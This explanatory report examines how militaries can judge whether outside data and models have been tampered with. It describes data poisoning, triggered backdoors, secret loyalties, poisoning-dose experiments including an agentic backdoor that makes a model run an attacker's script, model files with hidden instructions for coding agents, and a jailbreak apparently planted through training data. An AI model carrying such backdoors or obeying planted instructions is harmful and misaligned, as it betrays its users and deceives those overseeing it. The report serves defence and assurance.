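# Assessing the integrity of outside data and models in military AI systems

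## Outside data and models in military AI, and what integrity means

Armed forces build many of their artificial intelligence (AI) systems partly from data and trained models that others made. Someone may have tampered with these before the force received them, which could make the finished system behave in ways the force did not intend. Assessing the integrity of outside data and models means judging, from the available evidence, how confident the force can be that no one has tampered with them.

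In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an army wants software that sorts the vehicles in drone images into tanks, military trucks and civilian cars. Its engineers download a general image-recognition model from a public website. An allied army provides a large store of drone footage in which its analysts have marked and labeled the vehicles. A contractor then adapts the model to the footage and delivers the result.

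The labelled footage is training data, the examples from which a model learns. The model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how it turns an image into an answer. During training, a program feeds the model an image, compares its answer with the label, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times over the whole dataset. The contractor's job is fine-tuning, which means continuing this process from weights that already work, using a smaller and more specialised dataset. The downloaded model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, whether or not its makers have disclosed the data used to train it.

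In *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, an Alan Turing Institute study, Powell and Oswald (2024) count a system as third-party AI if at least one stage of its design, development or deployment happens partly or wholly outside the organisation that will use it. The vehicle classifier meets this definition in three ways. Their list of possible third parties ranges from start-ups to other national security agencies, so friendly governments count as outside sources, as companies do.

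### What the user can see of each source

The army has the open-weight model's whole file, so it can run the model, copy it and take it apart. It often also has a model card, a short document in which the makers describe the model's purpose, training data and known limits. But it has no contract with the makers and may not know who they are. In Powell and Oswald's interviews, government interviewees complained that people can "just write down an opinion" on a model card, and that existing cards don't cover how the makers defended their data against tampering.

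The army knows the ally and can watch the footage and read the labels, but it is harder to find out how they were produced and handled. *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a paper by Yasmin Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément for the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes military data as scattered among services, allied forces and private contractors, who process it to different standards and may be unable or unwilling to release it. Classification and encryption obstruct sharing even between partners. The army may therefore receive labelled clips without the original sensor files, the analysts' instructions or any log of who handled the material.

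A contract gives the army leverage over a contractor that it does not have over the makers of a free download. How much the army can see depends on the contract's terms, and according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, standard defence contracts do not secure the data rights and through-life assurance that AI systems need. Powell and Oswald found suppliers reluctant to disclose details that touch on trade secrets, and one official told them that data provenance was the "biggest issue" in third-party AI, partly because worries over copyright stop suppliers from being open. Provenance is the recorded origin and history of a dataset or model, and a contractor may not know all of it because it often has suppliers of its own.

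### Integrity and its neighbours

An input has integrity if nobody has secretly or wrongly altered it in a way that changes how the system behaves. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) define the term almost the same way for whole AI systems, as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise outputs or behaviour. They take it from information security's standard triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability. An enemy who steals the vehicle classifier's weights breaches confidentiality, while one who knocks out its servers attacks availability. If the enemy changes the weights so that the system classifies certain tanks as cars, that is an attack on integrity, and the army may go on using the system without noticing.

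Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has been neglected compared with availability and confidentiality. Outages cost companies money, so the market gives them a reason to protect availability. Confidentiality has at least a published threat model and defensive framework from the research organisation RAND. They found no equivalent for integrity. They write about the most advanced general-purpose models, but their definition of integrity applies equally well to a small image classifier.

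A loss of integrity can be accidental. If a faulty file conversion shifts every label by one frame, the footage has lost its integrity. An open, authorised change does not compromise integrity. For example, the contractor may deliberately repeat images of a rare vehicle so that the model learns to recognise it. A producer who plants false labels in its own dataset and presents it as honest work destroys the dataset's integrity, just as an intruder would.

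Data poisoning and backdoors are two kinds of tampering that recur in this field. Data poisoning means planting or changing training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a word in a text or a pattern in an image. A backdoor can result from poisoning, but an attacker can also create one by altering a finished model.

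The main official text on these risks is guidance signed by agencies from eight countries. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's intelligence and cyber security agency, first published it in October 2025. The agency's summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), records that seven partners joined for the expanded version of March 2026: agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and the US National Security Agency, which released the text as [an information sheet of its own](#). The guidance is for large organisations and governments that build, buy or run AI, and makes no special provision for armed forces.

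Integrity is easy to confuse with other desirable properties of data. The ally's footage can lack any of the properties below and still be intact.

| Property | Question about the footage | A failure without any tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Do the labels match the vehicles that were there? | A tired analyst marks trucks as tanks |
| Representativeness | Does it cover the conditions that the classifier will meet? | All of it shows desert, and the army will fight in forest |
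| Confidentiality | Who else has a copy? | An enemy has copied it and changed nothing |
| Fitness for the task | Does it suit this particular use? | The labels separate vehicles from buildings but not tanks from trucks |

Data that nobody has tampered with can still be poor enough to get people killed. In the CIGI paper, Afina and Grand-Clément cite a case that the research group AlgorithmWatch exposed in 2020. Google's image-recognition service labelled a temperature-measuring device as a gun when a dark-skinned hand held it, and as an electronic device when the same image showed a fair-skinned hand. They treat this as bias, with no suggestion of an attacker, and warn of what the same error would do in a targeting system. The Australian Signals Directorate also separates poor data from deliberate tampering. It matches data poisoning to categories of attack in *Adversarial Machine Learning*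 (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, but matches low-quality or biased data to none because nobody intended those flaws.

The confusion is more dangerous when good results hide tampering. Banerjee and Aarne describe an autonomous drone that works normally until its camera picks up a particular visual marker, and then malfunctions or fails to engage. Suppose the army's classifier identifies 96 of every 100 vehicles correctly in trials, but someone has poisoned the footage so that it labels any vehicle with a certain painted pattern as a civilian car. If no trial image contains the pattern, the score is 96 with or without the backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne separate sabotage, which degrades a model's performance and which ordinary performance tests can catch fairly easily, from subversion, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker. A backdoor is a form of subversion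 and can stay inactive throughout an evaluation.

Data quality standards alone do not close this gap. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), the British directive on dependable AI in defence, defines correct data as relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The directive expressly covers object detection in surveillance systems, but a million frames of footage could include a few hundred doctored ones and still pass any practical check of those four criteria. So the ministry needs its separate requirements for provenance and security.

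### Examining the item and examining the producer

An army can judge an input by examining the item itself. It can check the ally's labels against the images, run the downloaded model on pictures of its own, and search the weights for anything odd. It can also examine the producer: who made the item, by what process, under whose rules, and how well they guarded it meanwhile. Banerjee and Aarne's proposed defences divide along roughly this line, with audits of data and models on one side and security for the developer's infrastructure on the other. Records of where data came from belong to both. (They add monitoring of the system in use, for the case where certainty about its integrity is never on offer.)

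Inspecting the item works well when there is little of it, but checking a sample of a large dataset can easily miss tampering. Suppose an attacker has doctored 200 frames in footage containing a million. An analyst who looks at 1,000 frames picked at random has about an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one doctored frame. To have a 95 per cent chance, the analyst must look at about 15,000 frames, or about 150,000 if the same 200 are in a dataset ten times the size. These figures assume that the analyst can recognize a doctored frame on sight, which a competent attacker will have tried to prevent. Automated filters can check every frame, but they also have difficulty recognizing doctored ones.

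Models pose a different problem because they contain no written instructions to review. In conventional software, a reviewer or a security tool can look for a suspicious instruction in the code a programmer wrote. Banerjee and Aarne explain that a model's behaviour comes from training, so the effect of poisoned data is dispersed in what the model has learned, with no altered line of code to flag. The army can have every weight of its open-weight model and still be unable to tell what the model will do with an image the army has not tested.

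Both difficulties give the user reason to examine the producer. If the army cannot establish from the footage alone that it is clean, it can at least ask how the ally's analysts worked and who had access to their machines. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly says that, for risks to data, prevention often works better than detection. It advises readers to get data and models from reputable providers where they can, but warns that a provider's reputation does not remove all the risk.

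That warning deserves weight because a careful and honest producer can pass on material that somebody corrupted upstream. The directorate notes that poisoning is especially hard to find when the data was compromised at its source. Much of the evidence about a producer also comes from the producer. The army therefore still has to test the item, even if the tests are weak, because test results are the only evidence it produces itself.

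### The claim, and the parts of a measure

A confidence measure is a grade for how strongly the evidence supports the claim that nobody has secretly or wrongly altered an item in a way that changes how the system behaves. The army in the example needs three grades, for the downloaded weights, the ally's footage and the fine-tuned model that the contractor delivers. The delivered model's grade depends on the other two because fine-tuning starts from the downloaded weights and trains the model on the footage. A contractor who does everything right can therefore still deliver a compromised classifier. A high grade would not show whether the classifier does its job well.

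No armed force appears to have published a working measure of this kind. The Ministry of Defence requires confidence in an AI system to be proportionate to how much people rely on it, but it provides no scale and leaves the officials who own the risk to judge whether the evidence is adequate. The gap was already known in September 2022, when Heather Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned at a workshop held for the US Army that no standard method existed for assessing trustworthiness across AI products (National Academies, *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence*, 2023). *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, January 2026) found that a range of factors still limited both the supply of AI assurance services and the demand for them.

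The nearest thing in use is the assurance case, a document that sets out claims about a system and argues for each from evidence. Powell and Oswald propose one for British national security. The experts they interviewed broadly agreed that assurance does not mean ranking AI systems against each other by number, and some feared that it would turn into rubber-stamping and create a false sense of security. Grading one claim about one item would go further than an assurance case, but it is a much smaller task than ranking whole systems, so the objection to ranking mostly does not apply. The fear of false security still applies, because a commander can read a grade in a second and may never look at the evidence behind it.

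Evidence of integrity starts with the producer. Production evidence shows how the ally collected and labelled its footage or how the model's makers trained it. Governance evidence shows who had authority over the work, what rules applied, and who could approve a change. Security evidence shows how well the producer kept intruders and disloyal staff away from the data and the weights. Custody evidence records who held the item between its creation and its arrival, and what they did to it. The army adds the results of its own tests when it receives the item.

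These different kinds of evidence will sometimes conflict, as when a contractor's paperwork is in order but its model behaves strangely in trials. To combine them, assessors need rules for weighing each piece of evidence and for showing what is unknown. Someone then has to decide whether to accept the item, restrict its use, test it further or refuse it. The same grade can justify different decisions for different uses, because a classifier that helps analysts sort archived images can run on weaker evidence than one that proposes targets.

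## How data and models are corrupted before they arrive

An attacker can tamper with outside data or models at any stage, from the first photograph to the final download. Different people have access at each stage, and their tampering leaves different traces. The army's vehicle classifier is vulnerable at every stage because the downloaded model was trained on web images, allied analysts labelled the footage, and a contractor trained the final classifier.

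### Collection, labelling and storage

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes data collection as typically the stage most exposed to tampering by outsiders, because developers with limited resources adopt public datasets or gather material from the internet.

Some public image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately. An attacker who buys a listed address can swap the picture after the curators have approved it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) repeats a 2023 estimate that poisoning 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 of its 400 million captioned pictures, would cost about $60. A user can detect a swap only if someone kept a record of the original picture.

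*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much planted text gets into training data. The researchers found comments on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 pages from a public web archive. They replaced the comments in stored copies with their own text and ran the pages through software that prepares training data for an open language model. Text extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13 per cent chance that an attempt to plant text on a random page would get it into the training data.

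To get 250 documents into the dataset, an attacker would therefore have to try to post comments on about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation. The true number is probably higher, since the calculation assumes that every comment section accepts the attacker's post and that no moderator deletes it. The planted text remains visible to anyone who inspects the dataset, but the dataset is too large for anyone to read in full.

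At the labelling stage, the ally's analysts or hired workers can corrupt the data. One disloyal annotator can mark enemy tanks as civilian trucks, and a classifier trained on those labels will under-report tanks. Anyone who compares the labels with the pictures can spot the mislabelling. In clean-label poisoning, which Hershkovitz describes as harder to detect, the attacker leaves the label correct and alters the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Routine steps such as standardising the images and removing duplicates may then erase the irregularities that would have exposed the attacker.

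Once the footage is on a server, an intruder or a system administrator can change pictures and labels together. The files then differ from those the analysts approved, and the access logs may show who opened them. Detecting the difference requires a saved copy of the approved version, and the logs are reliable only if the attacker could not edit them.

### Training

An attacker usually needs to be inside the developer's organisation or network to interfere with training itself. Banerjee and Aarne call the poisoning of public web data a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker cannot control what survives filtering or what the model learns from it. An insider can study the filters and design examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also think developers probably vet the later, more specialised training data less strictly, because developers expect attacks to come from the public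 internet.

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, advocates covertly poisoning adversaries' military AI. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), he writes that recruiting an engineer who works for the adversary is the hardest and riskiest way to do this, but also the most likely to succeed.

An insider can also change the training procedure instead of the data. *BadDet+* (2026) presents an attack on object detectors, which locate and name the things in an image. The attack adds a penalty to the formula that training minimises. One of the contractor's engineers could make that change, but someone who can only slip pictures into a dataset could not.

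Crude damage to the finished weights is easier to trace. According to Banerjee and Aarne, setting many weights to zero leaves an obvious pattern, and adding random noise causes a jump in errors that stands out against the snapshots developers save during training. They worry more about an attacker training a poisoned model separately and swapping it for the real one. The army can compare a model against the developer's snapshots only if the developer shares them.

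### Packaging, publication and download

A model file may include settings, text that the software adds to every request, and program code, as well as weights. Whoever packages the model can tamper with any of these, as can anyone who takes over the publisher's account or uploads a copy under a similar name.

In November 2026, a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found five malicious ones, downloaded 2,428 times in total. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes two campaigns, both using GGUF, a common file format for running language models on one's own computer. In the larger campaign, the attacker hid a Windows remote-control program at the end of the file. A later change to the chat template, the text that wraps each prompt, made the model print the command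 that would unpack the program. The other campaign hid instructions meant to make AI coding agents fetch and run a script.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but that did not remove copies hosted elsewhere. On that day KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that one of the files was still available from Ollama, another distribution service, where the page showed 173 downloads. The file's digital fingerprint matched that of the malicious original.

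Some attackers disguise malware as a model without including a working one. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog found a supposed language model whose files were a program for stealing passwords and keys. If the user had allowed the repository's own code to run, the program ran before the software read any weights. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

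Malicious code in a model file is a different problem from a corrupted model. The code attacks the computer that opens the file, and the model's weights may be sound. A backdoored model may contain no malicious code, in which case a virus scanner would find nothing. If the army copied only the weights into a new file, it would remove any malicious code but keep the backdoor.

The altered chat template falls between the two because it changes how the system behaves without changing its weights. It still counts as a loss of integrity. The scan found hidden programs and instructions, so five in 3.27 million is not an estimate of how many models have backdoors in their weights.

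### Sabotage and subversion

Ordinary trials usually reveal the effects of sabotage such as scrambling the labels on a tenth of the ally's footage. The army may still not recognise the attack, because a model that scores 85 when its builders hoped for 95 can seem to have fallen short for ordinary reasons. To suspect tampering, the army needs good grounds for expecting a higher score.

Subversion can also be easy to notice if the planted behaviour is constant. Banerjee and Aarne regard a language model with a fixed political slant as the least worrying form, because evaluators can expose the slant by asking enough political questions. They consider backdoors harder to detect, and secret loyalties the most worrying form. A model with a secret loyalty works for the attacker across many situations and needs no trigger. It must be able to plan, so secret loyalties are a concern for advanced language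 models but not for a vehicle classifier.

An attacker can corrupt how a model treats one narrow group of inputs, which Hershkovitz calls subpopulation poisoning. This attack falls between constant bias and a hidden trigger. Suppose one type of tank makes up 2% of the test images and the classifier now misses all of them. The overall score drops by at most two percentage points, probably too little to prompt an investigation. A separate score for each vehicle type would expose the problem if the test set includes that type.

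A weakness that looks like a backdoor may not have been planted. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began its TrojAI programme on backdoored models in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An enemy can exploit these shortcuts as if they had been planted. An assessor who finds a trigger can therefore conclude that the model is unsafe to use, but needs other evidence to conclude that anybody tampered with it.

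### How much poison a language model needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and generally gave the larger models proportionately more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish.

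Models of all four sizes learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise when their training text included 250 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text, about 600 times less than the 0.1 per cent earlier work had assumed.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to the contractor's work. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger accompanied them. They increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. A contractor therefore cannot count on diluting the poison with more clean data.

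The 250-document result covers only gibberish, which is about the simplest behaviour to plant, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviour may need more documents. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw language model into a product. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model Souly and colleagues tested was far smaller than the most advanced models, and that their experiment does not prove 250 documents could teach one of those to leak data.

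A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to implant a harder behaviour and tracked it through later training. When the trigger appeared, the model was meant to download and run the attacker's script. They first trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, 0.1 per cent of which was poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that operate a computer by typing commands.

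The trigger made a large difference. When it was an ordinary-looking file path containing a particular company's name, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts in 92.7 per cent of tests. The figure was 10.5 per cent when the trigger was a rare string of symbols. Without a trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and they scored as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests.

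Hu and colleagues also reduced the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, using only the rare string. In a single training run, the largest model then issued the command in 1.4 per cent of tests. That is ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed, for a much weaker effect, which supports the view that attackers need more poisoned documents to instil harder behaviours. The result also shows that a user cannot rely on later clean training to remove the effects of poisoning at the start.

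The evidence on model size is mixed. Larger models were more vulnerable to Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor, which worked in 13.1 per cent of tests on the smallest model and 51.9 per cent on the middle one. Banerjee and Aarne cite a comparison of 24 models in which the larger ones also picked up harmful behaviour faster from a little poisoned data. But Graf and colleagues found that a larger model kept less of the effect of poisoning after fine-tuning on clean data. They planted a preference for one company over its rival in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept under 15 per cent. Perhaps clean examples weaken a general preference more than a triggered response because they often touch on the preference but never contain the trigger.

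Filtering the data may not help if the attacker has planned for it. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) developed a method, Phantom Transfer, that hides poison in otherwise harmless training data. The poison survived all 11 data-level defences they tried, including having another model paraphrase every example. They used the method to plant behaviour that a password switches on.

### Poisoned images of military vehicles

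Most of the recent experiments use language models, but the army's classifier works with pictures. The closest test is in *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), from TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation. The researchers collected 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They blended a small coloured patch into a share of the training images, changed the labels in those images to "military truck", and fine-tuned two existing detectors on the altered data. An enemy could later attach the same patch to a real tank.

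The table gives the patch size that worked best at each dose. Attack success is the share of patched test images that the detector wrongly labelled as trucks. The F1 score combines missed and false identifications on clean images, and 100 is the best possible score.

| Detector | Training images poisoned | Attack success | F1 on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 80.1 |
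| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 71.5 |
| YOLOv10 | None | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 87.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 79.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 69.1 |

This is a poor backdoor because the attacker has to poison an enormous share of the data, and the damage to normal performance would probably reveal the attack. The detectors also mistook clean images for trucks about as often as patched ones, or more often, so they may have learned more from the wrong labels than from the patch. In effect, the poisoning mostly made the detectors less accurate instead of letting the attacker control their errors with the patch. Liezenga and colleagues still cautiously conclude that such patches could threaten military detectors.

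Other attacks on image systems are more effective. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested models that answer questions about pictures, and found that image triggers worked poorly with 1 per cent of the data poisoned but consistently at about 5 per cent. *BadDet+* likewise reports that earlier attacks on object detectors had limited practical effect, and presents a more robust one that can also make marked objects disappear from the results. That attack requires control over training, so it is a greater concern with the contractor than with the ally's footage.

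The TNO dataset is so small that 40 per cent of it is fewer than 600 pictures, so the high percentages do not show that images are safe. The experiment does not show whether a dataset of a million frames would need 400,000 poisoned ones or a few hundred, and Souly and colleagues tested only language models. It is therefore unknown whether 200 doctored frames in a million could plant a working backdoor in the army's classifier.

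### Cases outside the laboratory

The malicious files on Hugging Face were real attacks on users, but confirmed poisoning of a model in use is much rarer. The best-known case concerns DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight language model. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had published jailbreaks, texts that get a model to ignore its maker's restrictions, on the code-sharing site GitHub. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report that R1 dropped its restrictions when a user mentioned Pliny's work and asked the model to free itself. They conclude that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the planted text.

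Banerjee and Aarne treat this as a successful backdoor, but the evidence is indirect. Figueroa and Pliny infer the poisoning from R1's behaviour and show none of its training data. In a similar jailbreak of Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the model found Pliny's text through its search tool, according to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*. A security researcher therefore classed the attack as indirect prompt injection, in which a model obeys hostile text that it reads while working, so Qwen's weights could have been clean. The case that R1 was poisoned thus depends heavily on Figueroa and Pliny's statement that the trick needed no live internet connection. Poisoning is plausible, but only DeepSeek's training records could confirm or rule it out.

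Hershkovitz presents four prominent cases of data poisoning as real-world, though two were research demonstrations, one on web datasets and the other on a model for dosing the drug warfarin. In the third case, users of Microsoft's Tay chatbot taught it to produce racist messages in 2016. In the fourth, material from a Russian-linked propaganda network has reached Wikipedia, where AI developers may collect it.

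None of the four involves a military system. Conti's military examples in the Lieber Institute article are hypothetical, and no government appears to have publicly confirmed that anyone poisoned a military AI system in service. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none has been poisoned. When a backdoor works, the result looks like an ordinary error, such as a missed tank. A force that traced the error to poisoned data would also have good reason to keep quiet.

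## Records of how data and models were produced and governed

When an army uses footage labelled by an ally's analysts or downloads a model trained by strangers, it has not seen the work done and depends on the producers' records. A detailed record lets the army compare the item it received with the item the producer made. Some of the working practices behind a good record also make tampering harder.

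### Facts about production

These are the production facts that matter most for the vehicle classifier, with the tampering that each could expose or hinder.

| Recorded fact | Tampering it could expose or hinder |
|---|---|
| Who collected each clip | Clips that an outsider slipped in, which match no collector on the list |
| Sensor, place and time of each clip | Faked or substituted footage, if its resolution, terrain or shadows do not fit |
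| Who labelled each frame, and when | A disloyal analyst, whose labels lean in one direction |
| How analysts settled disagreements | False labels from one person acting alone |
| What the producer filtered out, and by what rule | Selective deletion, such as the removal of every image of one tank |
| Which images or labels came from software | Poison that entered through the generating software |
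| Which parent model the producer started from, and which version | A backdoor inherited from the parent, or a swapped model |

Most of these facts are useful only if the producer recorded them for each item. If the producer recorded only that nine trained analysts labelled the footage, the army cannot tell whether one of them was disloyal. If the producer also recorded who made each label, the army might find that eight analysts marked about 10 per cent of vehicles as civilian and the ninth marked 20 per cent. The ninth may simply have had clips of a town, where more vehicles are civilian, but the army would know which frames to label again.

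If two analysts label each frame independently and a third settles conflicts, a disloyal analyst acting alone cannot get a false label accepted unless they are the third. The record must therefore keep the two original labels and the final one. Otherwise, nobody could tell if the third analyst always settled conflicts in favour of "civilian truck".

Labelling records do not help against clean-label poisoning, because the attacker alters the pictures and leaves the labels correct. Someone has to compare the pictures with the sensor's original files to find the altered ones, so the record must identify those files. Deletion is easy to overlook because every remaining file is genuine. If an insider removes all 3,000 frames of a new tank, a producer who logged the number of frames before and after each filter will have to explain why 3,000 are missing.

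A dataset's labels may come from software or from an earlier project. In *TEDI*, Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) examined the documentation of 114 datasets that contain human voices. Software generated 28 per cent of the annotations, 36 per cent came from existing data, and 12 per cent had no stated origin (some annotations had more than one origin). Reusing annotations can carry a mistake or a planted label from an older dataset into a new one, even if the new dataset's producer did nothing wrong.

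A downloaded model may be a fine-tuned version of another model and have inherited its problems. If researchers find a backdoor in a widely used model, an army can tell whether its classifier descends from that model only if every developer in the chain recorded which model they started from.

### Facts about governance

The army needs a named owner who can answer questions about the footage and who will hear first if something goes wrong, though naming one does not expose tampering. Approval rules do more to stop an attacker. Without them, a single engineer could add the *BadDet+* attack's penalty to the training formula. If a colleague has to approve every change to the training code, the engineer must disguise the penalty or recruit the colleague.

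Version control keeps every past state of a set of files, with the author and time of each change. It would let the ally list every label changed after the analysts had finished. An intruder who can rewrite the history can hide such a change, so the history needs its own protection.

Retaining the raw data lets investigators compare it with the delivered dataset when they suspect that images were altered. Retaining raw video is expensive, and an ally may have reasons to destroy sensitive originals. Without the originals, however, investigators cannot determine whether a suspicious frame was altered after the sensor recorded it.

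Incident reporting matters because an allied producer may discover an intrusion months after delivery. If the producer must report it, and the army has recorded which clips went into which model, the army knows which systems to withdraw. Powell and Oswald also recommend contract terms that require suppliers to preserve a snapshot of the system when it causes harm, since a later update could erase the evidence.

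### The documents that carry these facts

A datasheet is a structured description of a dataset. The format comes from *Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Its questions cover why someone created the data, how they collected and processed it, and who maintains it. The datasheet is the natural place for the ally to explain its labelling rules, but a record of who labelled each frame belongs in a data file that accompanies the footage.

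A model card does a similar job for a single model. A system card covers all the models in a finished system and the other components and safeguards around them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 is a long document with no fixed form, so it lacks the standard headings that would make a gap visible. Powell and Oswald complain that readers of such cards can easily be convinced by the evidence in them without noticing what is missing.

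An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable list of the datasets, models and software used to build an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials, an inventory of the components in a program. With AIBOMs, a force with hundreds of models could search for every one that used a dataset later found to be poisoned, instead of having someone read every model card. An AIBOM does not show whether the listed components are sound.

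Producers can also sign any of these documents digitally. A signature helps show who issued a record and that nobody has changed it since, but a signed record can still be false.

### The system card for British national security

Powell and Oswald designed a system card for third-party AI. It has six parts: a summary, the mission and its legal basis, the supply chain, performance and security, ethics, and plans for later review. The supplier and the agency should ideally fill it in together, because neither knows the whole history.

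The supply-chain part of the card starts with a map that lists the organisation responsible for each stage of the system's life, or the department if the organisation has more than 100 people, and a person to contact there. The card also identifies any industry contributors who hold a security clearance and can discuss sensitive uses openly.

The next heading is provenance, which the card divides into data, hardware, computing power, models and the assembled system. Under data, the supplier describes the training data, its sources and how it changed over time, with links to the full datasets and any audits if possible. Under models, the supplier gives details of every model in the system and of earlier versions, so the army's contractor would have to declare the downloaded model. The data section does not cover who labelled each item or how the labellers settled disagreements, so the army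 would have to add questions about both.

The last heading is a supply-chain risk assessment. Acceptable evidence includes reports of site visits by officials, proof that the supplier follows a recognised supply-chain security framework, and checks on whether its other customers raise concerns. If the supplier refuses to give information and no contract requires it to, the agency fills in what it can and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

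Powell and Oswald want suppliers to back each claim on a model card with evidence, in response to the complaint that people can fill in cards with mere opinions. They also want the people who fill in the card to be separate from those who assess it. They considered a single set of compulsory tests, which would make systems easy to compare but could turn into box-ticking. They also considered letting suppliers choose from the many assurance methods available, which suits varied systems but leaves everyone confused about what counts as evidence. They settled on a short list of methods approved for national security, with advice on choosing among them and completed cards as examples.

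Powell and Oswald left that list for others to write. Without it, a questionnaire that the supplier completed about its own data collection counts as evidence under the same heading as an official's report of a site visit, and the card has no scale to show that the report is worth more. One official raised with them whether a supplier's refusal to reveal its training data should be a warning sign in itself, but they did not settle the question.

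The proposal is based on a literature review, interviews with 28 people from government, industry and academia, and a workshop with 11 industry representatives, all conducted between June and September 2023. These sources are good evidence of what practitioners found lacking, but the study does not show that the card would catch tampering, because it applied the card only to three invented cases.

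Powell and Oswald therefore asked agencies and suppliers to try the card on real systems in place of model cards. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had already built Bailo, which stores model cards centrally and requires a technical and a policy review of each. Powell and Oswald wanted such platforms to add separate workspaces for suppliers and agencies. Two years later, Knack, Shute and Ashurst still found obstacles to AI assurance in British defence, which suggests that documentation on this scale had not become routine.

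### How complete the records are

Large AI companies disclose little about their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public, and the average score was 41. The companies averaged 31 per cent on how they acquired their data and only 15 per cent on its size, make-up and availability. The overall average was 58 in 2024, but only nine indicators stayed the same and the researchers made several others stricter, so it is hard to say how much of the fall reflects greater secrecy.

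Other researchers have examined the records of individual datasets and models. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025, first published in 2023) checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets from four websites against a checklist based largely on datasheets. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an open-source tool to generate AIBOMs for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. The table shows how often the facts most relevant to integrity appeared.

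| Fact | Records examined | Share that contained it |
|---|---|---|
| How the producer collected the data | 100 datasets (Rondina and colleagues) | 53% |
| How the producer sampled, cleaned or labelled it | same | 39% |
| When the producer collected it | same | 19% |
| Who collected it, and for what pay | same | 8% |
| How to contact the owner | same | 30% |
| What happens to old versions | same | 0% |
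| Names of datasets behind the model | 97,940 models (Erfan and colleagues) | 39% |
| Known technical limitations | same | 17% |
| Parent models | 13 companies (Wan and colleagues) | 54% |

Rondina and colleagues looked only at the page where a user downloads the data, so some of the missing facts may be in research papers. They also found that a website's design strongly affected which facts were recorded. Some facts appeared for every dataset on sites with a box for them and for none on sites without one. An army may therefore get much better records, with little extra effort, by giving its allies a form with a box for each fact it needs.

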